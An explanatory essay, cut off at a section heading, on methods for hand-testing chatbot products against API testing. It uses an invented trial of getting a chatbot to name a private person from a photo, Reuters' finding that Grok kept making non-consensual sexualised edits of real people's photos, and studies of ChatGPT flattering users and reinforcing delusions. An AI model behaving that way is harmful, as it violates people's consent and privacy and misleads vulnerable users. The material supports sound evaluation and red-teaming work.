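# Testing multimodal AI products by hand: strengths, uncontrolled conditions and small samples

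## What a hand test of an AI product consists of

In a hand test of an AI chatbot, a person opens the chatbot's public website or app, uploads a picture or a recording, types a question, reads the answer and writes down what happened. Chatbots answer messages in ordinary language, and the best-known ones are now multimodal, which means they take in or produce images, audio or video as well as text. Most people use them through the website or app, called the user-facing interface. Developers and most researchers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to a model and collect the answers automatically.

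Anyone with an account can test a product by hand, and an outsider may have little choice but to do so. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke's *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that an auditor without programmable access to a product can either query it by hand or build a copy by giving the product's hidden instructions to a publicly available model. The copy represents the product fairly only if the auditor knows which model the product runs on, what the instructions say and what extra safeguards the product has, and outsiders seldom know all of that.

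### An invented test of 40 trials

Later sections return to the following invented test. A tester uploads a photograph of a private person, someone with no public role, to a chatbot and asks who the person is. The tester knows the person's name, and the chatbot normally declines to answer. The tester tries 40 times with the same photograph, using four wordings of the question, A to D, ten times each. The tester makes all ten attempts with wording A first, then all ten with B, then C, then D, in one browser logged in to one account throughout. The tester alone reads the responses and decides which of them name the person.

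| Condition | Trials | Breakthroughs, as labelled by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 2 |

Each of the 40 attempts is a trial, meaning one run of a prompt or scripted conversation from a defined start to a labelled response. A condition is the set of features that the tester deliberately varies or holds fixed. Here the wording varies and the photograph stays the same. A breakthrough is a trial in which the system does what it normally refuses or fails to do, which in this test means giving the person's real name. The breakthrough rate is the probability that a trial in a given condition is a breakthrough. The tester can't observe this probability directly but may estimate it from the observed share of breakthroughs, which is two out of ten in condition D.

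### From the upload to the count

A hand test examines the whole system, not the model alone. A good deal of other software sits between the input and the output. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of a request into nine layers, one of which is the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a model as the trained algorithm that makes predictions or decisions, and a system as one or more models combined with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces.

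The photograph first passes through the web page or app, which may process it before sending it on. (Wang and colleagues sent only plain text, so they did not measure what happens to an uploaded picture.) The company's servers then identify the account. The subscription tier, the features switched on for that user and any experiment the company is running can all affect which version of the product responds. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show different versions to different users to compare them, and a tester usually cannot find out which group an account belongs to.

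Next the product assembles the model's input. Besides the photograph and the question, this can include earlier turns of the conversation, the user's saved preferences, and a system prompt, which contains instructions that the company writes and the user does not see. The product also selects the model, and its choice can depend on the message. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in 2025 that it might move users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower reasoning model (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*).

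The company also sets how much reasoning the model does before it answers and how much randomness enters its choice of words. Even with the randomness set to zero, answers still vary somewhat, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators. The same photograph and question can therefore get different answers when nobody has changed anything, which is the basic reason for running more than one trial.

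The model may also use tools such as web search while it works on a reply. In the invented test, a name from a search result could look the same on the screen as a name from the model alone. Other software then formats the reply, adds citations and may filter it before it reaches the screen. A single exchange would not reveal some safeguards, such as the monitoring and action against accounts that Ahmad and colleagues mention as ways a company enforces its policies.

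The last step in the path is the rater, the person or program that assigns the response to a category such as refusal or breakthrough. The rater's decision is a measurement, with its own errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the criteria for success, as an ideal expert would apply them, from the judge who applies them in a test. A tester wants to know whether responses meet the criteria, but the count is a total of the judge's verdicts.

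The tester controls both ends of this path but sees little of what happens between them. Wang and colleagues could hold some layers fixed and imitate others through the API, but could not observe the serving hardware or confirm which exact model version had answered. A tester who gets a surprising reply therefore cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model, the hidden instructions, a tool or a filter caused it.

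Kirgis and colleagues tested by hand whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking in long conversations. They took 14 opening messages from an earlier benchmark and had another language model play the user. Research assistants pasted that model's messages into the ChatGPT website one at a time and copied ChatGPT's replies back to the model, for 20 turns per conversation. The researchers used new accounts with paid subscriptions, and temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next. Two assistants and a language model checked every reply for eight behaviours, including flattery, harmful advice and referral to outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. Testing two versions of ChatGPT took 28 conversations and 560 pasted messages, and the researchers ran another 28 conversations through the API.

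In that study, each trial is a whole conversation. ChatGPT-5 on the website scored 0.78 for sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive praise. The researchers averaged the strength scores over the 20 turns of each conversation and then over the 14 conversations. A single reply can contain several instances of different strength, so 0.78 does not mean that 78 percent of the replies flattered the user.

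### Testing by hand, by program, and in search of failures

The terms "manual", "automated" and "red-teaming" describe different aspects of a test, though people often use them as points on one scale. These aspects are who sends the messages, what route the messages take, who labels the responses, and what the tester is trying to achieve.

| Test | Source of the messages | Who sends them | Route | Who labels the responses |
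|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | The tester | The tester | Website | The tester |
| Kirgis and colleagues, website part | A language model, from 14 fixed openings | Research assistants | Website | Two assistants and a language model |
| Wang and colleagues, website part | Existing benchmarks | A program | Website | A program, with human checks |

The last row shows that a test of the public product need not be manual. Wang and colleagues wrote software that operates chatbot websites through a browser. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) explain in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that such software can send more prompts, spread more evenly over time, from the same network address and with the same browser settings each time. It is still slow compared with the API. Wang and colleagues cut one set of benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make repeated runs through the websites feasible,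 and limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours. A person working by hand will manage far fewer, which is why hand tests tend to end with tens of trials.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "automated evaluation" in a narrower sense, to mean scoring that involves no direct human judgement of individual answers. By that definition, an evaluation would count as automated even if a person pasted in 40 prompts by hand, as long as a program graded the replies. Ahmad and colleagues use "automated" mainly to mean that models or templates generate the prompts. Readers of a report should therefore check which step the word describes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards institute that ran until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as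 only beginning to emerge.

Red-teaming is defined by its purpose, which is to find failures. A US executive order of 2023, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined it as organised testing that aims to uncover weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming as an attempt to go beyond safety benchmarks for models by imitating real attacks on complete systems. The work can be manual, automated or a mixture, in which people write the first prompts and a program generates more from them. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, in which ordinary people use a system under controlled conditions and find failures that experts might not think to look for.

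Many hand tests are not red-teaming. Someone who uploads 50 ordinary receipts to see how often a chatbot reads the total correctly is measuring performance and has no reason to prefer failures. A red team is trying to find flaws, so it sensibly drops an approach that yields nothing and tries another. The share of its attempts that succeed therefore depends heavily on how it searched, and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter the same flaw.

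### Three claims and the evidence for each

A tester may claim that something can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it happens more often in one condition than in another.

A single genuine case is enough to show that something can happen. Ahmad and colleagues report that people testing GPT-4o's speech mode for OpenAI found instances where the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. This finding clearly mattered even without a percentage. The evidence has to show that the event happened and fits the definition, so the quality of the record matters more than the number of trials. A good record includes the uploaded file, the whole conversation, the date, the account and the model name on the screen. OpenAI generally asks its outside testers for the prompt and response or the full conversation, a category, a level of risk, and notes on how they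 judged that level. If the single case is mislabelled, the claim fails because no other case supports it. Not observing an event is much weaker evidence that it cannot happen. For example, ten refusals in condition A do not show that wording A can never produce a name.

A claim about a rate needs a defined set of trials. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify what counts as success, the range of requests, and the test conditions. The invented test defines success clearly, as a response that gives the person's real name, but its range of requests is very narrow. Forty uploads of one photograph can provide evidence about how the product treats that photograph in that account and session. Estimating a rate for photographs of private people in general would require many photographs, chosen by some rule. The tester must also keep every trial, including the dull ones, because the rate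 is calculated from all of them.

The definition also includes the method of counting successes. One tester might report the share of trials that succeed, and another the share of prompts that succeed at least once in ten tries. If each independent trial has a 5 percent chance of success, ten trials will include at least one success about 40 percent of the time. The two testers could then truthfully report success rates of 5 percent and about 40 percent for the same product on the same day.

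To claim that something happens more often in one condition than in another, a tester needs two rates that measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow an example from medicine. Suppose that 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. That difference is a fact about those patients. Inferring that it holds for other patients depends on how many people took part and how the researchers assigned them to treatments. Deciding whether the new treatment is better requires a further judgement, because side effects and cost may matter too. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients took part. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots, for instance by counting a hesitant guess as a breakthrough in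 one condition and as a refusal in another.

Even with matching definitions, a confound can spoil the comparison. A confound is something that varies with the condition and could itself explain the difference in results. When Wang and colleagues compared websites with APIs, a model update between the two measurements would have been a confound, so they held each question back until every session was ready and then submitted it everywhere within seconds. In the invented test, condition D differs from the others in its wording, but it also comes last, after the same account has already sent the same photograph 30 times. The two breakthroughs might therefore reflect the wording, the order or chance.

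## What testing the product shows that testing the model can miss

A company can test a model on thousands of questions before release and still misjudge how the product will behave in public. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) describes the performance and safety of such systems in real use as very often "poorly anticipated and understood". Trying the product itself is the most direct way to find out how it behaves, and sometimes a single result can answer a question.

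### How one case proves possibility

Suppose the company behind the chatbot in the invented test announces that its product never names private people from photographs. The two breakthroughs in condition D refute that claim, and one would have been enough. The other 38 trials do not change this, because they only help show how often the product names people.

The argument depends on several premises, any of which could be false. The reply must have come from the product itself, not from an app that imitates it. The name must be correct, and the tester must not have supplied it by accident, such as in the uploaded file's name or earlier in the conversation. The company's claim must cover the version tested and the date of the test.

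Even when all of this holds, a breakthrough shows only that the product could do this on that day. Possibility alone means little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and a vast range of replies have some tiny chance of appearing. A breakthrough is worth reporting because it turned up within a small number of attempts. If the chance in each trial were one in a million, only about one in 25,000 tests of 40 independent trials would include a breakthrough. A tester who sees a breakthrough in 40 trials can therefore set aside a one-in-a-million accident as the explanation, provided that the tester would have reported the 40 trials whatever happened. If thousands of people try and only the one who succeeds posts a screenshot, it still proves that a breakthrough is possible but is very weak evidence of how often one occurs.

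An API test gives weaker evidence about the product than a test of the product itself. The product might have a filter that blocks a name the model gives through the API. It also has its own hidden instructions and perhaps a search tool, so it might name a person whom the model refuses to name through the API.

### The Reuters test of Grok

The news agency Reuters used this kind of argument in early 2026 to check a company's announcement. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available through Musk's social network X or in a separate app. In January, after worldwide outrage over sexualised images that Grok had made of women and some children without their consent, X announced restrictions. It blocked Grok from generating such images in public posts on X and promised further limits in places where the content is illegal. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces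 sexualized images*, published on 3 February, examined whether, and under what circumstances, the chatbot would still make them.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the design more fully. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to alter the photographs to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and presented the subjects as friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to this. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

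| Dates (2026) | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases from mid-January, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, including some of the same cases, they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. Neither warning reliably stopped Grok, but judging whether the warnings had any effect would require knowing how many prompts containing each one failed.

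Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none produced any images. This shows that the requests were not so mild or ambiguous that any image editor would have carried them out.

Some of the 45 images from the earlier January batch may predate X's ban on such edits, so they may not all show that Grok continued to produce them afterwards. Babel's *Попри нові обмеження чат-бот Grok продовжує створювати сексуалізовані зображення*, a Ukrainian news site's summary of the findings, dates the ban to 15 January, the middle day of that batch. The 29 images from late January came after the ban and are enough to establish that the behaviour continued.

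Reuters could not determine whether the fall from 82 to 67 percent reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. X and xAI did not respond to questions about changes between the two batches. The batches also differed in size, so the reporters cannot have used the same set of prompts both times, and a different mix of prompts could have changed the percentage. This uncertainty is a weakness of testing only the product. If the reporters could also have sent a fixed set of prompts to the underlying model on both dates, they could have begun to separate a change in the model from a change elsewhere.

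On the other hand, testing only the model would have missed the most useful finding. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request. Babel reports that this happened in the separate Grok app. The restriction covered one way of reaching Grok but not another, which a tester can discover only by trying both.

The reporters also had to interpret the results. Grok failed to produce the requested kind of image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but The Independent reports only seven messages that described a request as inappropriate. At other times Grok gave no response, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different, apparently computer-generated people. A program that checked only whether a sexualised image came back might have counted those pictures as fulfilled requests, whereas a reporter who had uploaded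 a colleague's photograph could see that the face was somebody else's. Counting every error message as evidence of a safeguard would be equally wrong.

After receiving an image, at least one reporter told Grok that the subject had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept producing them. A follow-up like this can test whether new information about harm changes the product's behaviour, which a single prompt can't do.

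The test did not measure how many such images Grok was producing for the public. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI, over Grok's images in November 2026. *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok* (2026) mentioned the Reuters finding only as evidence that Grok had kept producing such images after the new curbs. To show the scale of the problem, Virginia's lawsuit cited a separate study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok had generated and posted millions of sexualised images on X between December 2025 and January 2026.

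### The same openings through the website and the API

Reuters compared products with one another. To find out how a product differs from the model inside it, researchers have to send the same inputs to both, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their study of delusional and conspiratorial conversations.

The study's design gave the API a good chance of matching the website. OpenAI offers API versions of its chat models, and says the GPT-5 one points to the version "currently used in ChatGPT". The researchers used this version and its GPT-4o equivalent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. They ran 14 conversations for each combination of model and route (API or website), 56 in all. Research assistants transferred the messages by hand in the website conversations.

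On both routes, the language model Kimi K2 played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. Only the 14 opening messages were identical across the routes, because Kimi K2 wrote each later message in response to ChatGPT's previous reply. A small difference in an early reply could therefore grow over the 20 turns. This is realistic, but it means the study compares whole conversations rather than answers to the same 20 questions.

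The assistants rated four negative behaviours (flattery, emotional escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (disagreement, calming the conversation down, steering it to safer ground and referral to outside help). The table shows the total of the strength ratings in each group, averaged over replies. The standard error, in brackets, indicates how much this average would typically change if the researchers repeated the study with 14 new conversations.

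| Version and behaviours | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, negative | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) |
| ChatGPT-4o, positive | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-5, negative | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| ChatGPT-5, positive | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much better on the website than through the API, whereas ChatGPT-5 showed slightly more negative and fewer positive behaviours on the website. The evidence for the ChatGPT-4o difference is stronger. Its gap of 5.3 in negative behaviours is more than twice the standard error of about 2 (treating the two sets of conversations as independent). For ChatGPT-5, the gap in negative behaviours is only 0.31, well under half its standard error, so the data are compatible with no difference. Its gap in positive behaviours is larger, at 1.83 with a standard error of about 1, but is also uncertain because there were only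 14 conversations in each setting.

The study's most dramatic ratio is for referring users to outside help, where ChatGPT-4o scored about 40 times higher on the website (0.81) than through the API (0.02). The API score amounts to around six points in total across 280 replies, so one or two more referrals in one conversation would have changed the ratio a lot. It is safer to say that ChatGPT-4o almost never suggested outside help through the API and sometimes did on the website.

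The difference between the website and API results matters most to anyone who wants to know how much OpenAI improved its product. ChatGPT-4o's score for negative behaviours was about three times ChatGPT-5's on the website and more than six times through the API. The gap was even wider for positive behaviours, whose score rose from 2.39 to 3.22 between versions on the website but from 0.29 to 5.05 through the API. ChatGPT-5 did better both on the website and through the API, but a researcher with only the API results would have reported a much larger improvement than website users got.

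The gap also depended on the length of the conversation. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o began reinforcing delusions and escalating almost at once. On the website it did less of both at first but got worse, and after about turn 15 the two versions looked similar on both behaviours. A short test would have made the website version seem more restrained than it was in long conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues can't say which part of the product caused the differences. They assume that the website and the API used the same base model, but list other things that could differ, including later training, hidden instructions, tools, safety filters and numerical compression of the model. The API requests also went through OpenRouter, which is another possible source of difference. The website may also have moved some sensitive conversations to another model, and the researchers knew of no way to test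 that at scale through the API.

### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

A study of 56 conversations on one theme does not establish whether such gaps are common. Wang and colleagues looked for them in ordinary question-answering, testing two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, three of Anthropic's Claude and two settings of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Six test general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, and the other three test social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. They put each question to each system five times by each route between March and May 2026.

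API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than website scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse on their websites, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash in its "thinking" setting) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The largest gap is about the same as the average difference between two successive GPT versions measured through the API, which was 4.5 points in either direction.

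The websites were also less consistent than the API. Wang and colleagues measured test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same question are either both right or both wrong, at 94.8 percent on the websites and 96.9 percent through the API. One correct answer on a website is therefore a slightly poorer guide to the next answer than the API results would suggest.

These averages conceal some very large gaps:

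| System | Benchmark | API score | Website score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sycophancy | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | WinoGrande | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast setting | Sycophancy | 85.8 | 66.8 |

The sycophancy benchmark uses posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a counterpart that reverses who behaved badly, and a system loses a point if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku did this in 27 percent of pairs through the API and in 56 percent on its website. Six of the seven systems were more sycophantic by this measure on the website. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found that ChatGPT-5 scored almost the same for flattery through the API and on the website. But they counted overt praise in long conversations, and a chatbot can take someone's side without praising them.

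WinoGrande consists of short puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The puzzles raise no obvious safety concern, so a content filter is unlikely to explain a 19-point drop. Repeated runs of GPT 5.4 Thinking on these puzzles also agreed much less often on the website, 77.5 percent of the time compared with 95.9 percent. A tester who tried a puzzle once on the website could easily get a different answer on a second try.

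Models sometimes scored higher on their websites than through the API. On the test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9 percent on its website and 91.5 percent through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant on that test through the API, but lower on the website. The ranking also reversed on WinoGrande, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku by five points through the API and trailed it by less than one point on the website.

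The researchers measured how well whole rankings carried over using a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 for factual knowledge, where scores ran from about 12 to 63 percent, and only 0.11 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which every system scored between about 92 and 96 percent. An API leaderboard can therefore still separate a strong product from a weak one, but it is a poor basis for choosing between products that score within a few points of each other.

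Wang and colleagues tested whether adjusting the API could reproduce the website's behaviour, which would make testing the website unnecessary. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. Agreement between repeated runs fell to 95.4 percent, close to the website's level, but the average accuracy gap between the API and the website, ignoring its direction, only went from 6.5 points to 6.4. For four models, they also varied the randomness settings, which had no significant effect on accuracy, and the amount of reasoning, which had an effect in one case out of eight.

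This is good evidence that the obvious settings do not explain the gap, but the search was incomplete. The circulated instructions may have been out of date or missing parts. The experiments with randomness and reasoning used only the bias test and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and neither has the largest gaps. Neither set of experiments covered Claude Haiku's 28-point gap in sycophancy. The researchers also could not confirm that a website and its matching API ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from the model itself. The cause matters a great deal to an engineer who has to repair the product, but little to someone deciding whether to trust an API score as a description of it.

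### Differences that reverse between versions

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that an auditor could measure the difference between websites and the API once and correct for it afterwards, as they could if the difference were always the same. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on an online medical consultation platform and submitted each one three times to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, through both ChatGPT and the API. Each submission was the only message in a new conversation.

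| Average over 50 questions | GPT-5.3 website | GPT-5.3 API | GPT-5.4 website | GPT-5.4 API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 377 | 268 | 451 | 425 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.0 | 8.9 | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| Answers that ask for more information | 76% | 54% | 52% | 77% |

With GPT-5.3, the website's answers were easier to read than the API's and more often asked the patient for details. With GPT-5.4, both differences reversed, as did the difference in the amount of formatting. A correction that an auditor had worked out for GPT-5.3 would have made the estimates for GPT-5.4 worse.

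The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question, then calculated what share of the combined list any two answers had in common. For GPT-5.3, two answers from the same route shared 65 percent on average, and answers from different routes shared 62 percent. They found no significant difference between routes in the levels of care that the answers mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department. API tests may therefore be reasonably good for checking which diagnoses ChatGPT raises, at least for single questions without personal history, but worse for checking whether patients will understand the answer.

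Web sources varied most. Two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question through the same route shared only 17 or 18 percent of the pages they cited, and answers through different routes shared 11 percent. Some of the apparent difference between routes is therefore ordinary variation between runs. Pu and colleagues could distinguish the two because they asked each question three times through each route.

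Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that safety evaluations should routinely cover such features, including consistency, wording, sources and whether safeguards hold. They object to the common practice of testing through one route and reporting a single accuracy figure, and worry that draft US guidelines for automated benchmarks could entrench it. The results from Pu and colleagues support this objection, because an accuracy score would have missed almost all of the reversals in the table.

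### The case for the API

API tests remain the better choice for many purposes. They are cheaper, so researchers can run the larger samples needed to detect small effects. In the study by Wang and colleagues, average accuracy was about 87 percent through the API and 84 percent on the websites. A researcher would need well over a thousand independent questions for each route to detect a gap of that size reliably, and would almost certainly miss it with forty trials by hand. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their small number of website conversations limits their statistical power.

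An API test is also easier to repeat. The researcher can publish the exact inputs and settings, and can often request a dated version of the model. The model's name alone is not enough, since one API version that Kirgis and colleagues tested had reversed its behaviour within two months. The researcher can also change one setting at a time, which a website user usually cannot do. For some people, the API is part of the product. If a hospital builds its own assistant on a company's API, API tests may be more useful to the hospital than tests of the company's public website.

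Despite these advantages, an API result is not evidence about the public website. Wang and colleagues rightly say that such findings describe the API configuration the researcher tested. A developer can sensibly use the API to look for problems across thousands of inputs, but needs to test the website before telling the public how often users will encounter them.

A more awkward objection to hand testing is that software can test the website too. Wang and colleagues wrote browser software that sent close to 1,500 prompts to each of seven systems five times, collecting around 50,000 website responses. Reuters, by comparison, sent Grok 98 prompts. A program could in principle have done the pasting for Kirgis and colleagues too. The evidence that websites and APIs differ supports testing the website, but none of it shows that a person has to do the typing.

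A company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its website, and the company may try to detect and block automated visitors. Wang and colleagues slowed their program down partly for that reason, and warn that other researchers may face legal obstacles. Their program also sent only text, and only one message per conversation. These limits explain why people still test by hand, but they could disappear if companies let researchers send large numbers of requests to the real product. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require such access for health chatbots.

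### What a person adds

People have a clearer advantage in noticing something nobody had thought to measure than in following up an odd reply. Models can follow up replies too, and Kimi K2 did so with every reply it received for 20 turns.

In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help, and the user finally agreed to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance, and later at the hospital, while still typing messages, and ChatGPT-5 responded approvingly. The conversation scores well for referring the user to outside help, but a human reader sees that the story makes little sense and that ChatGPT-5 went along with it. None of the rating scheme's eight categories covers that failure.

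While collecting answers, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's replies on the website began with a short preamble about how the model would approach the question, and that the website's copy button left it out. They therefore selected each whole reply by hand. The website's answers averaged 451 words with the preamble and 380 without it, compared with 425 for the API's answers. Collecting the replies with a program that relied on the copy button would have made the website's answers seem shorter than the API's, when the full replies that users saw were longer.

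The researchers also found that ChatGPT Health, a mode for medical questions that exists only inside ChatGPT, did not always switch on when selected. They selected it for all 50 questions, and it switched on for 42. The other eight were all about somebody else's health, such as a relative's. A parent who asks about a sick child may therefore get a different product from a patient who asks about their own symptoms. No test through the API could have revealed this. A program using the website could have recorded it, but only if its author had thought to check whether the mode was on.

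Human testers can also supply what a program can't, such as their own faces. The Reuters reporters used photographs of themselves, with one another's knowledge, so they could test how Grok treats pictures of real people without using a stranger's picture. They could also recognise whether a picture showed the right person.

Improvisation causes problems when a tester wants to measure how often something happens. If two reporters begin with identical prompts, but one gives up after a refusal and the other sends three more messages, their results are not comparable. The tester should decide in advance how many messages make up a trial and count only what happens within that limit. A response to a later, improvised message can still prove that the product is capable of producing it.

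## How browser, account, location and date can change the result

In the invented test, condition D produced both breakthroughs, but the tester also ran it last, so nobody can separate the effect of its wording from the effects of time and accumulated history. Many other features of a hand test can also affect the responses, including the browser, the account and the tester's location.

### Constant, random and confounded variables

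A variable that the tester did not mean to study can stay constant, change at random or change together with the condition being tested, and each case has a different consequence.

A factor that stays the same across conditions cannot by itself explain a difference between them, but it limits how far the result generalises. The tester used one account throughout, so the account alone cannot explain why condition D produced breakthroughs and condition A did not, but a different account might have produced no breakthroughs in any condition. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT with Enterprise accounts, which OpenAI sells to organisations, so their results may not hold for people on the free plan.

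A variable that changes at random adds noise but favours no condition on average. For example, if the chatbot searches the web, it may find different pages each time, as Pu and colleagues saw when they repeated the same health questions. With only ten trials per condition, one condition can easily get more of the helpful search results by luck.

Pu and colleagues collected their standard ChatGPT answers in April 2026 and their ChatGPT Health answers on 4 and 5 August, so the date was a confound, a variable that changes together with the condition being tested. The Health answers were slightly easier to read, but the difference could come from the Health mode or from something else that changed in the four months between. OpenAI's release notes listed no update to the model, GPT-5.3 Instant, during that time. This makes the Health mode the more likely explanation, though OpenAI may have made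 a change it did not announce.

The same variable can be constant, add noise or be a confound, depending on the design. The date is constant if a tester finishes every trial within a few minutes, but it adds noise if the tester spreads the trials over a month in random order. In the invented test, time is a confound because it changed with the wording.

### What the browser keeps and what the account keeps

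Browser state is the data that the browser and login session carry from one trial to the next. It includes cookies, which are small pieces of data that a website saves in the browser and reads on later visits, and local storage, which can hold larger amounts. A company could use cookies or local storage to recognise a returning visitor or to keep showing them the same experimental version. Wang and colleagues suspected that companies might also adapt replies to session tokens, which identify a login, or to the browser's "fingerprint", a combination of settings that can distinguish it from other browsers. They started with clean browsers as a precaution, but did not measure whether data from earlier sessions would have changed any answers.

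The evidence about open conversations is stronger. A chatbot normally includes earlier messages in the model's input, so an earlier refusal or a name the tester mentioned can affect the next reply. Research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues noted that behaviour could change within one conversation. In one case, ChatGPT-4o calmed the simulated user and recommended professional help during the first five turns, then began escalating rapidly around turn 7.

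Wang and colleagues looked for a similar effect with 200 questions from their social bias test. They compared their main website results with extra runs that put each question in a new conversation:

| System | Main website runs | New conversation for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.0% correct | 83.1% correct |
| ChatGPT Instant | 93.9% correct | 93.7% correct |

These differences are small enough to be chance. It is also unclear what the check tested, because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the main runs. In one, each prompt starts a new conversation, while in the other, all 200 questions run in one session with the history intact. If the first description is right, the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of conversation history. Even if the second is right, a series of unrelated multiple-choice questions is very different from 30 requests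 about one photograph.

Account state is the data the company stores with the account on its servers. It can include saved memory and custom instructions. Saved memory consists of facts or past conversations that the product may later add to the model's input. Custom instructions are directions the user writes once for the product to apply in future conversations. Clearing cookies doesn't delete any of this data, so it is available again when the tester logs back in.

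| Action | Earlier messages in the conversation | Cookies and local storage | Memory and instructions saved with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation | Left out | Kept | Kept |
| Create a new browser profile, log in to the same account and start a new conversation | Left out | Replaced | Kept |
| Create a new account in a new browser profile | Left out | Replaced | Replaced |

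*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, a 2025 paper by Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo that Wang and colleagues cite, found that identical prompts could get different responses in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions than from a model with no stored context. Pu and colleagues mention a recent lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs.

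The chatbot's memory could invalidate the invented test. If the tester had ever told the chatbot the person's name, the product might have saved it and supplied it in condition D. The reply would look like a major result, but the chatbot would only be repeating what the tester had told it.

### What temporary modes leave out

Several products offer a temporary or incognito mode, but a tester needs to check what each one leaves out. Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which, according to the OpenAI help page they consulted in April 2026, keeps an exchange out of ChatGPT's memory across conversations. The tester is still logged in, on the same plan and at the same network address, and so is not anonymous. Earlier messages in a temporary chat still affect later replies, so each trial needs a new temporary chat.

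A private browser window opens without the cookies from ordinary windows and discards its own when the tester closes it. But if the tester logs in to the chatbot there, the account's saved memory comes back.

Temporary modes are not always available in every part of a product. ChatGPT Health did not offer Temporary Chat when Pu and colleagues tested it, so they asked each question in a separate conversation and deleted it immediately. This probably reduced any influence of earlier conversations on later answers, but as outside testers they could not confirm that no data from the deleted conversations remained.

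Companies can change these features at any time, so the record of a test should include the help page's wording and the date. A tester can also check some of the page's claims directly, for example by writing a custom instruction to end every reply with a particular harmless word. If the word appears in temporary chats, custom instructions still apply there. The tester can then remove the instruction before the real trials.

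### Plans, usage limits and hidden versions

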